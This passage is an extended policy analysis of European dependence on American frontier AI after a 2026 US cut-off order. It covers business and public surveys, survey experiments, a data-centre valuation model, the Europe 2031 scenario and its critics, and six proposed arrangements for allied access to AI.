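Business managers are better placed than the public to notice dependence, because they sign the contracts. In January 2026, before the order, a survey by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) found that most firms considered themselves largely or completely dependent in AI and every other digital category except machine software.

The ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, surveyed 5,600 German firms in July, a month after the cut-off. According to European Cloud (2026), 88% used American digital services, and 42% of the firms aware of the risk planned no countermeasures. The rest presumably planned some, though these may have been as modest as backing up their data. Doing nothing may be sensible for a firm that uses AI to draft letters, because it could change supplier in a week.

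Purchases moved the other way. In September the German industry association Bitkom reported in *KI aus China?* (2026) that American providers were extending their lead among German companies that use AI. Some of those companies will have chosen their supplier before June, so this finding understates any change in preferences since then. Consumers behave similarly. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that in a survey of 1,004 people in Germany, 62% said they would accept short-term disadvantages for greater digital independence, but 55% found switching too cumbersome and only 6% used a European AI application.

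*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues, compared 28 studies and found that people typically said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid. At that rate, someone who says they would pay an extra €13.50 a month for a European model would actually pay about €10. The review mostly covered other kinds of goods, and people may find it harder to give up a chatbot that has already learned their habits.

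Weak public interest can also help a government that wants to reduce its dependence. France announced in January that its officials would move from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service by 2027, and 89% of YouGov's French respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Voters are unlikely to punish anyone for a change they have not noticed. Procurement officials may therefore matter more than public opinion, at least until the cost is large enough to compete with pension spending.

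### Experiments on promises and fear

Polls taken at different dates show how opinion changed but not why. A survey experiment gives randomly assigned groups different information and then asks them all the same question, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the information. Several such experiments concern alliances, with questions about war and nuclear weapons.

People are more willing to defend a country that is a formal ally. In the 2023 study *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war*, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Kirk Bansak asked people in 13 NATO countries to consider a Russian attack on Bosnia and Herzegovina, Finland, Georgia or Sweden, and varied whether the victim belonged to NATO. Membership raised support for defending all four. In an earlier experiment on Americans, Tomz and Weeks found that an alliance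 made the most difference when intervention was costly and the stakes were low. A written promise of access to AI might work similarly on American voters, by making it harder for a president to break the promise when keeping it was inconvenient. However, people may not feel the same moral duty to a government that has lost access to AI as they do to a country under attack.

Reassurance does not always reduce an ally's wish for its own capability. Lauren Sukin's 2020 article *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* reports an experiment in South Korea in which respondents who read about a more credible American nuclear guarantee became more supportive of a South Korean bomb. Sukin attributes this to fear of entrapment, since a protector that is ready to use nuclear weapons might do so when South Koreans did not want it to. Hosted AI carries less of this danger, so a firm promise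 of access should calm an ally more than the nuclear guarantee did. But an ally whose army relied on American targeting software might react more like the South Koreans.

A political shock can serve as an experiment if it happens while a survey is under way. *A Trump Effect on the EU's Popularity?* (Lara Minkus, Emanuel Deutschmann and Jan Delhey, 2019) uses Trump's election victory in November 2016, which came during a Eurobarometer survey. The EU was more popular among people interviewed after the result than among those interviewed before it. ECFR's May poll and the Digital Decade Eurobarometer cannot be used this way to study the Anthropic order, because both ended before 12 June, but a survey that was running that weekend could be.

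### An experiment on access to AI

All these findings carry over to AI, with the large reservation that people are less familiar with it than with war and nuclear weapons. Only about four in ten EU citizens use generative AI every week, and few of them are likely to know where the model runs or who could switch it off. Telling people about the dependence would probably change their answers more than telling them about NATO, because the information is new, but the effect might also fade faster.

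The experiment that would settle most would divide respondents in several allied countries into four groups:

1. The first group reads nothing about a cut-off.
2. The second reads that Washington cut off a model for everyone because of a security flaw.
3. The third reads that Washington cut off allies to win a trade concession.
4. The fourth reads the same story as the third, and also that the United States has since signed a treaty guaranteeing access.

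Comparing the second and third groups would show whether people object to the loss of the service or to the coercion. The fourth would show whether a guarantee can repair the damage. All four groups would then choose between two real vouchers, for example €20 towards an American AI service or €15 towards a European one, so that choosing the European service would mean accepting a smaller voucher.

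The samples would have to be larger than those of most polls. If 58% of the first group would accept a higher price, as in the Eurobarometer, detecting a rise to 63% with the usual 80% probability would take about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 per country. An ordinary national poll of 1,000, split four ways, could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with officials who buy software for ministries, replacing the vouchers with a choice between two contracts, since a few hundred of them may have more influence on an ally's hedging than all its voters combined.

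## Scenarios and economic models of future capacity

Opening a year late would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American AI data centre about $543 million over the site's life, compared with about $441 million if its electricity price doubled. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated both figures with a financial model that accompanies their June 2026 paper on a compute coalition.

In the model, projects take 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany, the slowest of the ten countries covered. Germany would therefore have fewer AI chips than expected for the size of its economy even if its government and companies tried as hard as the Americans, so a shortfall alone would not show that it was free-riding.

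### The Carnegie model

The ten countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. For each, the model adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus a final value of eight times average yearly earnings. It then discounts future money by about 6% a year above inflation, because companies value a dollar earned later less than one earned now. The other main inputs are:

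- a rental price of $10 an hour for Nvidia's GB200 chips, which customers use 70% of the time;
- new chips every four years;
- construction, electricity and tax costs in each country;
- the time each country needs to get a site running, averaged over two cases, one in which gas turbines power the site until the grid connection arrives and one in which the owner waits for the grid.

On these inputs, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion.

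| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Loses state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Pays moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The delay figure comes almost entirely from the discount rate. At 6%, $10 billion received one year late is worth 10/1.06 = $9.43 billion, a loss of $0.57 billion, which is close to the economic model's result. For a company with a discount rate below about 4.6%, delay would cost less than doubled electricity costs. But the economic model probably understates the harm to a company building frontier AI, since a late data centre also delays its next AI model.

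Doubling the price also understates the gap for Britain, where industrial electricity costs about three times as much as in the United States. Losses in the model rise in proportion to the price, so paying British prices would cost the American site about $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay would. Cheaper power may therefore matter as much to Britain as faster grid connections.

The UAE ranks first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. Small changes reorder the list. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. The ranking leaves out the war with Iran, although Iranian forces struck Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. Including a long war drops the UAE to sixth.

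Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their timelines as subjective estimates. For the United States, they averaged 20 sites from Epoch AI's database, then lengthened the result because queues for power are growing. For grid-connected sites in India, they relied heavily on two projects by one company. They have moderate-to-low confidence in every country's figure except the American one. The timelines also exclude choosing a site and getting early permits, when a slow planning system could cause much of its delay.

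Their most doubtful assumption is that customers pay the same everywhere. In the cloud prices they checked, most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, so South Korean prices might add nearly 40%, enough to move South Korea, the second-slowest country, to the top. They caution that those prices are for running models, not training them, and that new data centres could change them.

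The same sensitivity explains why bidders for the EU's gigafactories have worried so much about securing guaranteed customers. A government may help a site more by promising to buy computing time than by subsidising its electricity.

The paper argues that democracies should build AI capacity together, but its model does not test this. In the model, countries compete for a company's investment, and on its figures Germany's delays are a reason to build in Finland instead.

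### The story of Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Europe could lose its say over AI within five years. The group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it as a novella about two Europeans, one of them a Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously. Its *Summary* (2026) gives the main events.

| Year | Event in the story | Effect on allies |
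|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Criminals use a downloadable model as strong as Mythos, and organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most | The United States and China ban open-weight frontier models, so Europe depends more on American ones |
| 2028 | Washington makes the Netherlands stop selling ASML's older machines to China | Other EU members offer little support |
| 2029 | The United States rations frontier AI by country and halves most of Europe's computing allocation | An EU vote to retaliate falls short |
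| 2030 | An American AI company buys struggling European carmakers | China offers loans, and the EU begins to fragment |
| 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML | Europe must choose between the United States, China and isolation |

The group published the story on 11 June 2026, a day before the US government's order to Anthropic. Schaefer (2026) pointed out in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that the story did not have such a block happening until 2029. The order bore out the story's warning of a cut-off but is weaker evidence for the rest. The fictional rationing is a lasting response to a shortage of computing power, while the real order cited security and ended after 18 days.

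### Which numbers rest on data

Europe 2031 supports the story with a forecast of computing capacity, measured by electricity use.

| Step | Figure for 2031 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity | About 370 gigawatts, from 30 in early 2026 | Past growth, with an assumed slowdown from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 |
| Europe | Almost 21 gigawatts, just above 5% | A database of existing and announced sites, assuming that companies build most of them |
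| China | About 15% | An assumption shared with another forecasting group |
| Other countries | About 11% | Announced projects, plus judgement |
| United States | A little under 70% | Whatever remains |
| Europe in the alternative future | 15%, or about 55 gigawatts | A target |

The forecast world total has one independent check, the supply of ASML's most advanced machines. About 700 should exist by 2031. If half their output went to AI, they could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to draw 390 to 430 gigawatts, so the forecast is possible but leaves little room to spare.

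Europe's share rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028 and then falls back. This fall may be partly due to the method, because the world total follows a growth trend while Europe's figure depends on announced sites, and companies are less likely to have announced sites for 2031 than for 2028.

The group thinks Europe could aim for the 15% share on the way to matching its quarter of world output. That would require about 34 gigawatts more than the forecast. At the $50 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's Stargate plan, the extra capacity would cost about $1.7 trillion, or 8% of the EU's annual output, though private companies would presumably pay most of it. On the Carnegie timelines, a German site approved in January 2027 would not start running until mid-2030 and would reach full capacity a year later.

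### The critics and the replies

Much of the criticism concerns whether Europe needs the strongest models. Jo Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that last year's models are good enough for the vast majority of tasks. Shamir said much the same of European firms after the June order, but made an exception for cyber defence. The story's ransomware wave depends on that exception.

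Frederike Kaltheuner writes in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that rival models now take three or four months on average to match the frontier, by Epoch AI's measure, down from one to two years. The Europe 2031 scenario depends on this trend reversing. It also depends on the United States and China banning open-weight models, although China uses them to spread its technology abroad.

Europe 2031 has drawn more anger for its remedy than for its scenario. It recommends building data centres with American providers, under European jurisdiction, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. EuroStack, a campaign for European technology founded by the economist Cristina Caffarra, replies that this would entrench the American cloud companies through which the top models already reach customers. It also doubts that any promise of access would survive an order from the White House. EuroStack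 has an interest in the outcome because it wants more business for European suppliers, but the June order supports its doubt about such promises.

Kaltheuner uses the story to make a similar objection. In it, the US government halves Europe's allocation in 2029 as a routine decision during a shortage, and a guarantee that holds only while it requires no sacrifice from Washington would not have prevented this. She also calculates that 55 gigawatts running continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024.

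Daan Juijn, one of the scenario's writers, defended the partnership with American companies in June, before Kaltheuner's essay appeared. He told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), that an all-European build-out was no longer feasible and that Europe needed an intermediate solution while its own cloud companies grew. He told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the electricity to American-owned data centres on its soil. Like the host country's key in nuclear sharing, this control could stop a service but not restore it.

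Max von Thun argues in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that Europe's better threat is to restrict American companies' access to its market. He cites an estimate that AI labs confined to the United States would have to earn $2,400 a month from each of 70 million office workers. Juijn expects this threat to weaken, because labs with too few chips could sell all their capacity elsewhere.

Juijn and von Thun disagree about whether chips or customers will run short first. Chips are scarce now, which supports Juijn's view, but a slump in demand for AI would support von Thun's. The hourly price of renting a chip is a useful sign because it should fall if data centres start to lack customers.

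### A study of Europe's readiness

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (December 2025), Negele, Juijn and colleagues concluded that Europe is not adequately prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the study.

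The team reviewed about 300 documents to assess how well governments follow frontier AI, how strong Europe's position in the supply chain is, and whether its policies are coherent and well funded. They judged Europe weak on all three and estimated that its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. These findings are judgements based on reading the documents. The core review covered only documents in English, so it may have missed some work by national governments. The team stopped collecting documents in November 2025, before Mythos and the June order.

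Juijn, Negele and Michiel Bakker worked on both the study and Europe 2031, so the study does not independently confirm the story. It can still be used to check the story's pace. According to the study, AGI is plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, while in the story AI is already hollowing out European industry in 2030. The story therefore describes a fast version of what some of its writers expect.

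### What a scenario can show about cohesion

Europe 2031 (2026) states that its storyline is not a prediction. Kaltheuner counts five premises behind it, including very fast adoption of AI and a lasting lead for the strongest models. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% (0.8⁵). They probably tend to occur together, which would put the chance between 33% and 80%. Even a one-in-three chance of the losses in the storyline would justify some insurance, but it would not show that American-run data centres are the right kind.

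Written scenarios cannot show whether allies would stick together, because the writers decide how the allies behave. In Europe 2031 the other members fail to support the Dutch. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), which contrasts "winning" with "game over" in 2035, argues that the West can keep its lead only by pooling allied demand and production. Von Thun shows how easily the lesson changes by writing his own story, in which Europe goes bankrupt subsidising data centres and Washington then cuts off its cloud services.

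A scenario can, however, include a step that others can check, such as the EU's vote to retaliate in 2029. The EU's law against economic coercion requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 members with 65% of the population. Suppose Washington ranked EU members as it did in the 2025 chip rule, which exempted ten and capped 17. The 17 have only about 29% of the EU's population, so they would need the votes of several large exempted countries. A failed vote is therefore quite plausible if the ranking exempts Germany and France, and much less so if it caps them too.

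Exercises in which officials play the governments could test such a step better than a novel can, because the players decide how to vote. Existing games are mostly about other problems. A 2024 paper by the organisers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about governments and companies competing to build advanced AI, draws lessons from 43 sessions, but mainly about the race between rivals.

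An exercise on allied disputes could give officials from several EU members two versions of the 2029 rationing order, one sparing the largest countries and one treating every member alike. If officials from the spared countries still voted to retaliate, the scenario's account of a divided Europe would look too pessimistic. Real ministers might be more cautious than the players, since factories and elections could depend on their votes.

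## Proposed arrangements for shared access, compared

Europe 2031's remedy, American data centres in return for guaranteed access, is one of several proposals for sharing frontier AI among allies. The main designs are:

1. buying hosted access with a written guarantee;
2. joining an American list of trusted partners;
3. running American models on allied soil;
4. joining a development project led by the United States;
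5. building models together without the United States;
6. relying on open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

Allied data centres run mostly on American-designed chips, so all six arrangements leave Washington some control over the hardware. They differ in what else Washington can cut off and how quickly.

### A promise not to cut allies off

Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europe's access to American chips and models. The EU asked for this in June without success. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, because a company can't honour a contract that an export-control order forbids. To be of much use, it would need to state how much notice an ally gets, which dangers justify a cut-off, and what happens if Washington breaks the guarantee.

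An essay from the research group Forethought proposes that allies insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Such a rule would not have stopped the June order, which in practice took the models away from Americans too, but it would have ruled out restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations before allied ones.

The precedents are mixed. The GPS-Galileo agreement of 2004 settled a long dispute and required each side to consult the other before certain decisions. But the United States withdrew from its 1992 agreement with Europe on aircraft subsidies, and in 2018 it revoked Airbus's licences to sell to Iran.

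A guarantee of access would require little of Washington in normal times and would help American companies sell. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) argues that Washington should offer allies a stake because Europe is both a vast market for American technology and a co-producer of it. But under a guarantee, American officials would lose the freedom to act within hours when they think a model is dangerous.

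### A list of trusted partners

The G7's "trusted partner" talks in June came to nothing, but the idea may return. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) expects allies to lobby for tiered access if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheaper ones. Washington would then have the motive and the means to restrict the strongest systems, and allied government agencies would have the best chance of an exception.

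The diffusion framework of 2025 offended Poland and the Baltic states by ranking allies, so a list of vetted organisations would probably cause less offence than a list of countries. With such a list, Anthropic would also already know who held the exempt accounts. It switched its models off for everybody in June because it lacked that information.

This design suits Washington well, which would learn who uses the models and could reward allies that tighten their security. The White House already has a say over the partner lists for the most restricted models, so the design would require little new bureaucracy.

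### American models on allied soil

Hosting data centres does not by itself protect an ally from losing access. The French AI and Digital Council warns in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that data centres on French soil might help France bargain with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

Dual custody of the weights would go further. The owner would keep an encrypted copy on the ally's servers, and the chips would decrypt it only with the right keys. The idea appears to have no prominent advocate, although parts of it exist. NATO's nuclear bombs in Europe can be used only with the consent of two governments, and Google is supplying a NATO training centre in Poland with a cloud system that runs without an internet connection.

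Whether a model needs both governments' keys or only one matters more than who owns the building. If each government withheld its key in one year out of ten (an invented figure), for unrelated reasons, a model that needed both keys would stop in 19% of years (1 − 0.9²), and a model that needed only one would stop in 1% (0.1²). An ally that relies on a model every day would want either key to be enough, much as Britain can launch its Trident missiles without an American code. Washington would probably refuse, because the ally could then use the model for any purpose and might let it be stolen.

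One compromise would be an American key that Washington had to renew every 90 days and could not cancel in between. The ally would then have 45 days' notice on average. That would be enough to move most work elsewhere, but officials who feared an urgent danger might find the wait too long.

A small site would be affordable. A 20-megawatt site would cost about $1 billion at the $50 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's Stargate plan. American companies would gain sites and electricity they struggle to find at home.

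### A project led by Washington

Some researchers want the United States and its allies to train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. They expect a partnership to be more legitimate and more secure than development by large technology companies or a single state. Access to advanced chips would be a key reward for joining. The researchers accept that such institutions could take years or decades to build.

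The closest precedent is the failed Multilateral Force of the 1960s, in which allies would have paid for missiles whose use the United States could veto. Allies that helped fund an American-led laboratory would be in a similar position unless its founding treaty limited American control of the models. If members paid in proportion to income, as at CERN, the United States would pay about half of a NATO-wide project.

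An order like the one in June would also bar Dutch engineers from the joint laboratory that Dutch taxpayers had helped pay for, unless the law exempted the laboratory.

A joint project would give Washington money, researchers and allied support for its safety rules. US companies can already raise money and recruit worldwide, so allied support is the main attraction. The project would have to win over the companies that own the best models, or compete with them.

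### A developer without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" build frontier models jointly. These are countries with talent, data and chips, but not enough to reach the frontier alone. On their own, they can depend on American or Chinese models, or use less AI and fall behind. Members of the joint project would contribute money, chips, data or staff and share licences to the results. Most of the work would happen at a few core sites, and appointed leaders would run the project under the members' oversight.

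The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. It extrapolates these figures from past cost growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters, and warns that this method is unreliable. The figures exclude salaries and repeated experiments.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) includes such costs and estimates a total of about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, a little over 0.5% of the combined output of the EU and Canada. Chips and data centres take $275 billion to $300 billion, payments to win over voters and industries $80 billion, and staff $65 billion. Most of the rest goes on renting computers, buying out existing AI companies, energy and American coding tools. The plan needs about 3 million recent Nvidia chips, six times the combined minimum for the five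 EU gigafactories in the blueprint, and might produce a frontier model about two years after launch.

The two estimates differ largely because of a disagreement about scale. Abecassis and colleagues think that good design can replace some computing power, and they cite Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier for less money. Leicht objects that the low costs quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run. Leicht's figures are rough guesses, but the blueprint also assumed that the EU would have five gigafactories by 2027, and the first are now due in mid-2028 at the earliest.

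The blueprint's estimate of available talent is also optimistic. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes Canadians or Germans who have spent their careers in California and may not want to return.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, add that data centres in different countries can now work on the same training run, which might let members avoid the kind of quarrel over sites that delayed Galileo. Nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques for doing this work at the scale of the largest models. Pooling also does not create chips, and Europe has about a tenth as many as the United States. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that members would gain a say in how developers train and test a model, which no promise of access gives a customer.

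Galileo and Airbus support this design, since both survived long delays and established themselves alongside American products. The joint Franco-German fighter counts against it, because a partner with a strong company of its own could leave. Abecassis and colleagues expect members with different interests to find it hard to withhold the technology, but the EU kept Galileo's secure signal from Britain, which had helped pay for it.

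Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could form a coalition quickly, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Washington could also tempt individual members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls. The coalition would give Washington stronger allies, but would also create a rival to American companies.

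*Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) describes how some Canadian foreign-policy experts, seeking a first political step, urged Canada and the EU to adopt a "Middle Power Charter" on technology and other matters at their summit in Montreal. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's honesty about what would be required but worries that it becomes a case for doing nothing. Leicht does doubt that any government will do it, and for now prefers deals for access.

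### Open-weight models, or "build or surrender"

Allies can already download capable models. On a popular ranking, the best private model led the best open one by only 3.3%, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The lead is probably larger in harder tasks such as finding software flaws.

Open models can also be cheap. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral with open models, including the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi, on European servers and halved its costs, according to *造，还是投降？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

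Someone else still decides when the next version appears and on what terms, and Beijing may have a say in those decisions for Chinese models. CEPS describes the Chinese models' safeguards as weaker and European rules as hard to enforce. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in 2025, but anyone could still download the weights. Europe took a similar risk with Galileo, launching many of its satellites on Russian rockets until the invasion of Ukraine. Washington would gain nothing if allies ran their ministries on Chinese models, and would probably press them to stop.

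Europe has open models of its own. The German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a German-English model, in October (Hoeijmakers, 2026, *Kolibri and Europe’s Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem*). Mistral is the strongest European developer, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wants Europe to keep competing at the frontier.

*Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch, in a 15 October essay titled "Build or surrender", called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". The owner of a closed model sets its price, decides how customers may use it and chooses which versions stay available. Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, and Mensch expects AI to repeat the pattern. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* reported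 that Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of the value.

Mistral's Large 4 model put France third in the world for the power of its AI models, according to *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026). Mensch expects Mistral to catch up with the American companies within months, according to *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026). Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold in a year. But *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* (Paperjam) reports that it is investing only about €1 billion in research and development this year. Leicht's plan would spend about a hundred times as much each year.

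Commission President von der Leyen and the head of the Swedish legal AI company Legora think that Europe will gain more from using AI than from building frontier models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had argued in February that adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies is the race that countries in Europe's position can win. According to Huxiu, only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. But Legora's head conceded that getting the newest models later than American rivals is a disadvantage.

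Mensch has a commercial interest because he sells models, and the €260 billion figure is weak evidence about AI because it covers all cloud services and software. The argument about who sets the terms is stronger. Leicht objects that a developer a few months behind is useless whether or not Washington blocks access to frontier models. If it does, the developer's models are too weak, and if it does not, importing American ones is cheaper.

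The June cut-off fell between those scenarios. It lasted 18 days, and a slightly weaker model would have kept most services running. A European model could therefore be worth paying for as a backup, although Ecosia's choice suggests that customers won't pay for it unprompted. Governments could pay for one through public procurement. The EU's public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and Douglas Rediker of the Brookings Institution compares binding commitments to buy AI with Airbus's launch orders, according to Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026). Even 1% of that €2 trillion would be about 20 times Mistral's research budget.

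### The six designs side by side

| Design | Who holds the capability? | Who pays? | Who can stop its use? | Likely effect on cohesion | Cost to allies | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written guarantee | American companies | Users | Washington, by breaking its promise | Reassurance while the promise holds | Subscriptions | Months, once Washington agrees |
| Trusted partners | American companies | Users | Washington, by changing the list | Closer ties for members, resentment among the rest | Subscriptions and vetting | Months |
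| Models on allied soil | The American owner, with a copy on allied servers | The ally or the owner | Either government, if the model needs both keys | Probably like nuclear sharing, with arguments over control | About $1 billion for 20 megawatts | Months on existing chips, 2 to 3½ years for a new site |
| US-led project | The partnership | Washington and allies | Washington, unless a treaty prevents it | Close cooperation or a quarrel over the veto | A share of tens of billions of dollars | Years, perhaps decades |
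| Developer without the United States | The members | The members | The members; Washington for new chips | A shared hedge, with friction with Washington | $20.6 billion for a leading cluster in 2028, or $500 billion for the whole effort | About two years from launch to a frontier model |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with a copy | Users | Nobody for existing copies; developers for new versions; Washington for new chips | Little friction, unless the models are Chinese | Chips and electricity | Immediately |

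The best choice depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", or how far the best systems lead open models and other cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, open models and ordinary subscriptions cover most needs. If it is large and progress is fast, an ally needs reliable access to the best models. Winter-Levy finds that controlling a supply-chain bottleneck helps in almost every case.

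### If the June order came again

Suppose Washington bars every American developer from giving foreign nationals access to its strongest models. The order arrives without notice on a Friday evening and stays in force for a year. This goes only slightly further than the real order, since Winter-Levy notes that the US government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time in June.

| Design | Who loses what by Saturday | After a year |
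|---|---|---|
| Written guarantee | Every allied user loses the models | Still without them, perhaps with compensation |
| Trusted partners | Unlisted users lose the models; listed ones keep them if Washington honours the list | A divided alliance |
| Models on allied soil | The host loses the model if it needs an American key every day, and nothing if it holds its own key | The host has a model that is a year old |
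| US-led project | Allied staff and governments lose access, unless a treaty exempts them | Contributors have paid for a model they cannot use |
| Developer without the United States | The developer loses American coding tools, but its own model keeps running | Slower research |
| Open-weight models | Nobody loses an existing copy | Users have older models if no new ones appear |

Allies that use hosted models would again feel the loss most in cyber defence. A hospital that uses AI to summarise records could switch to an older model its staff had already tested. CEPS points out that the sites where people download open models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, are also American. A careful ministry would therefore keep its own copies of the models.

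If the order also covered chips, the last two designs would weaken gradually. Chips already in allied data centres would keep working, but capacity elsewhere would go on doubling every nine months. After a year, a frozen stock would have about 40% of its former share of the world total (2 to the power of −12/9). The developer without the United States would be affected most because it has to train a new model every few months. A ministry running a downloaded model could continue for several years before its chips wore out.

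A written guarantee would not help on the first evening of a cutoff, but it might make Washington less likely to order one. An ally could combine arrangements, for example by subscribing to an American model under a guarantee and keeping a tested open model ready. This would cost far less than building a frontier developer and would have covered most of what allies lost in June.

### What allies could trade for access

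Leicht argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that shared values and strategic logic have not protected alliances from volatile national politics, so allies should rely on leverage and mutual dependence. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States and its partners should aim for a supply chain in which each does what it is good at. Europe would offer its factories, industrial data and data-centre sites, while American laboratories would supply the models and form joint ventures with European manufacturers.

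The economist Cristina Caffarra objects in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this moves Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. A model deep inside a company would take in that company's processes, prices, contracts and trade secrets. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra adds that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, that this power depends on having alternatives, and that contracts rarely hold as circumstances change. Caffarra cites Europe's experience with app stores and search engines, whose owners had promised fair terms to the businesses that relied on them.

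A standard bargaining model shows where the two disagree. A manufacturer and an AI laboratory can earn 100 together. If each gets half of the gains from cooperating, the manufacturer receives (100 + m − l)/2, where m is what it could earn without the laboratory and l is what the laboratory could earn without the manufacturer.

| Situation | m | l | Manufacturer's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 40 | 30 | 55 |
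| After integration, if only the manufacturer becomes dependent | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| After integration, if both become dependent | 10 | 0 | 55 |

Leicht expects both sides to become dependent, while Caffarra expects only the manufacturer to. Caffarra is probably right about a single company, because a laboratory with thousands of customers can easily lose one. Leicht's case is stronger if European governments negotiate together over sites or machines that American companies cannot get elsewhere. In either case, a manufacturer that can switch to another model keeps m high, so even supporters of integration have a reason to favor the open-weight fallback.

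Leicht describes a harder form of leverage for a joint AI developer that excludes the United States. If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, its members would withhold Dutch lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia needs these, so it would lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf. The threat suits a dispute over chips, where both sides feel the damage gradually, but it is much less useful against a cut-off of hosted models, which does harm within hours. Leicht also calls it a risky bet, because it would use up leverage that allies could have applied to securing access.

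*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, another version of the Forethought essay, goes further and argues that allies should be willing to stop sending chips to the United States and turn to China if Washington refuses access they need for their security and China grants it. This threat is barely credible from NATO members, since they would lose American protection, and the countries nearest Russia would be the least likely to make it.

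### Washington's case against sovereignty

The US government thinks that allies should not want their own AI. Helberg (2026), the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that if forty governments each pay for a national model, they will all copy last year's product in markets too small to support it, while American firms invent the next one. Helberg's example is 5G. The United States had no equipment maker of its own, so American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on cloud services and software.

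This argument is partly persuasive, since forty national models would waste money, and the free-riding model gives a similar reason to pool small budgets. But waste is a weaker objection to one laboratory that many countries share. The 5G comparison also leaves out the difference that worries allies, which is that a hosted model, unlike a base station, may stop working after the sale.

Helberg published the essay on 23 June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. Reiners notes that the essay does not address why Europeans want sovereignty. In Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Rediker argues that Pax Silica can help allies resist Chinese pressure and cooperate on chips and minerals, but that American interests and a highly transactional administration shape it. Rediker wants countries to stop trying to build everything themselves and keep an alternative at each important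 layer, such as computing power, data and models.
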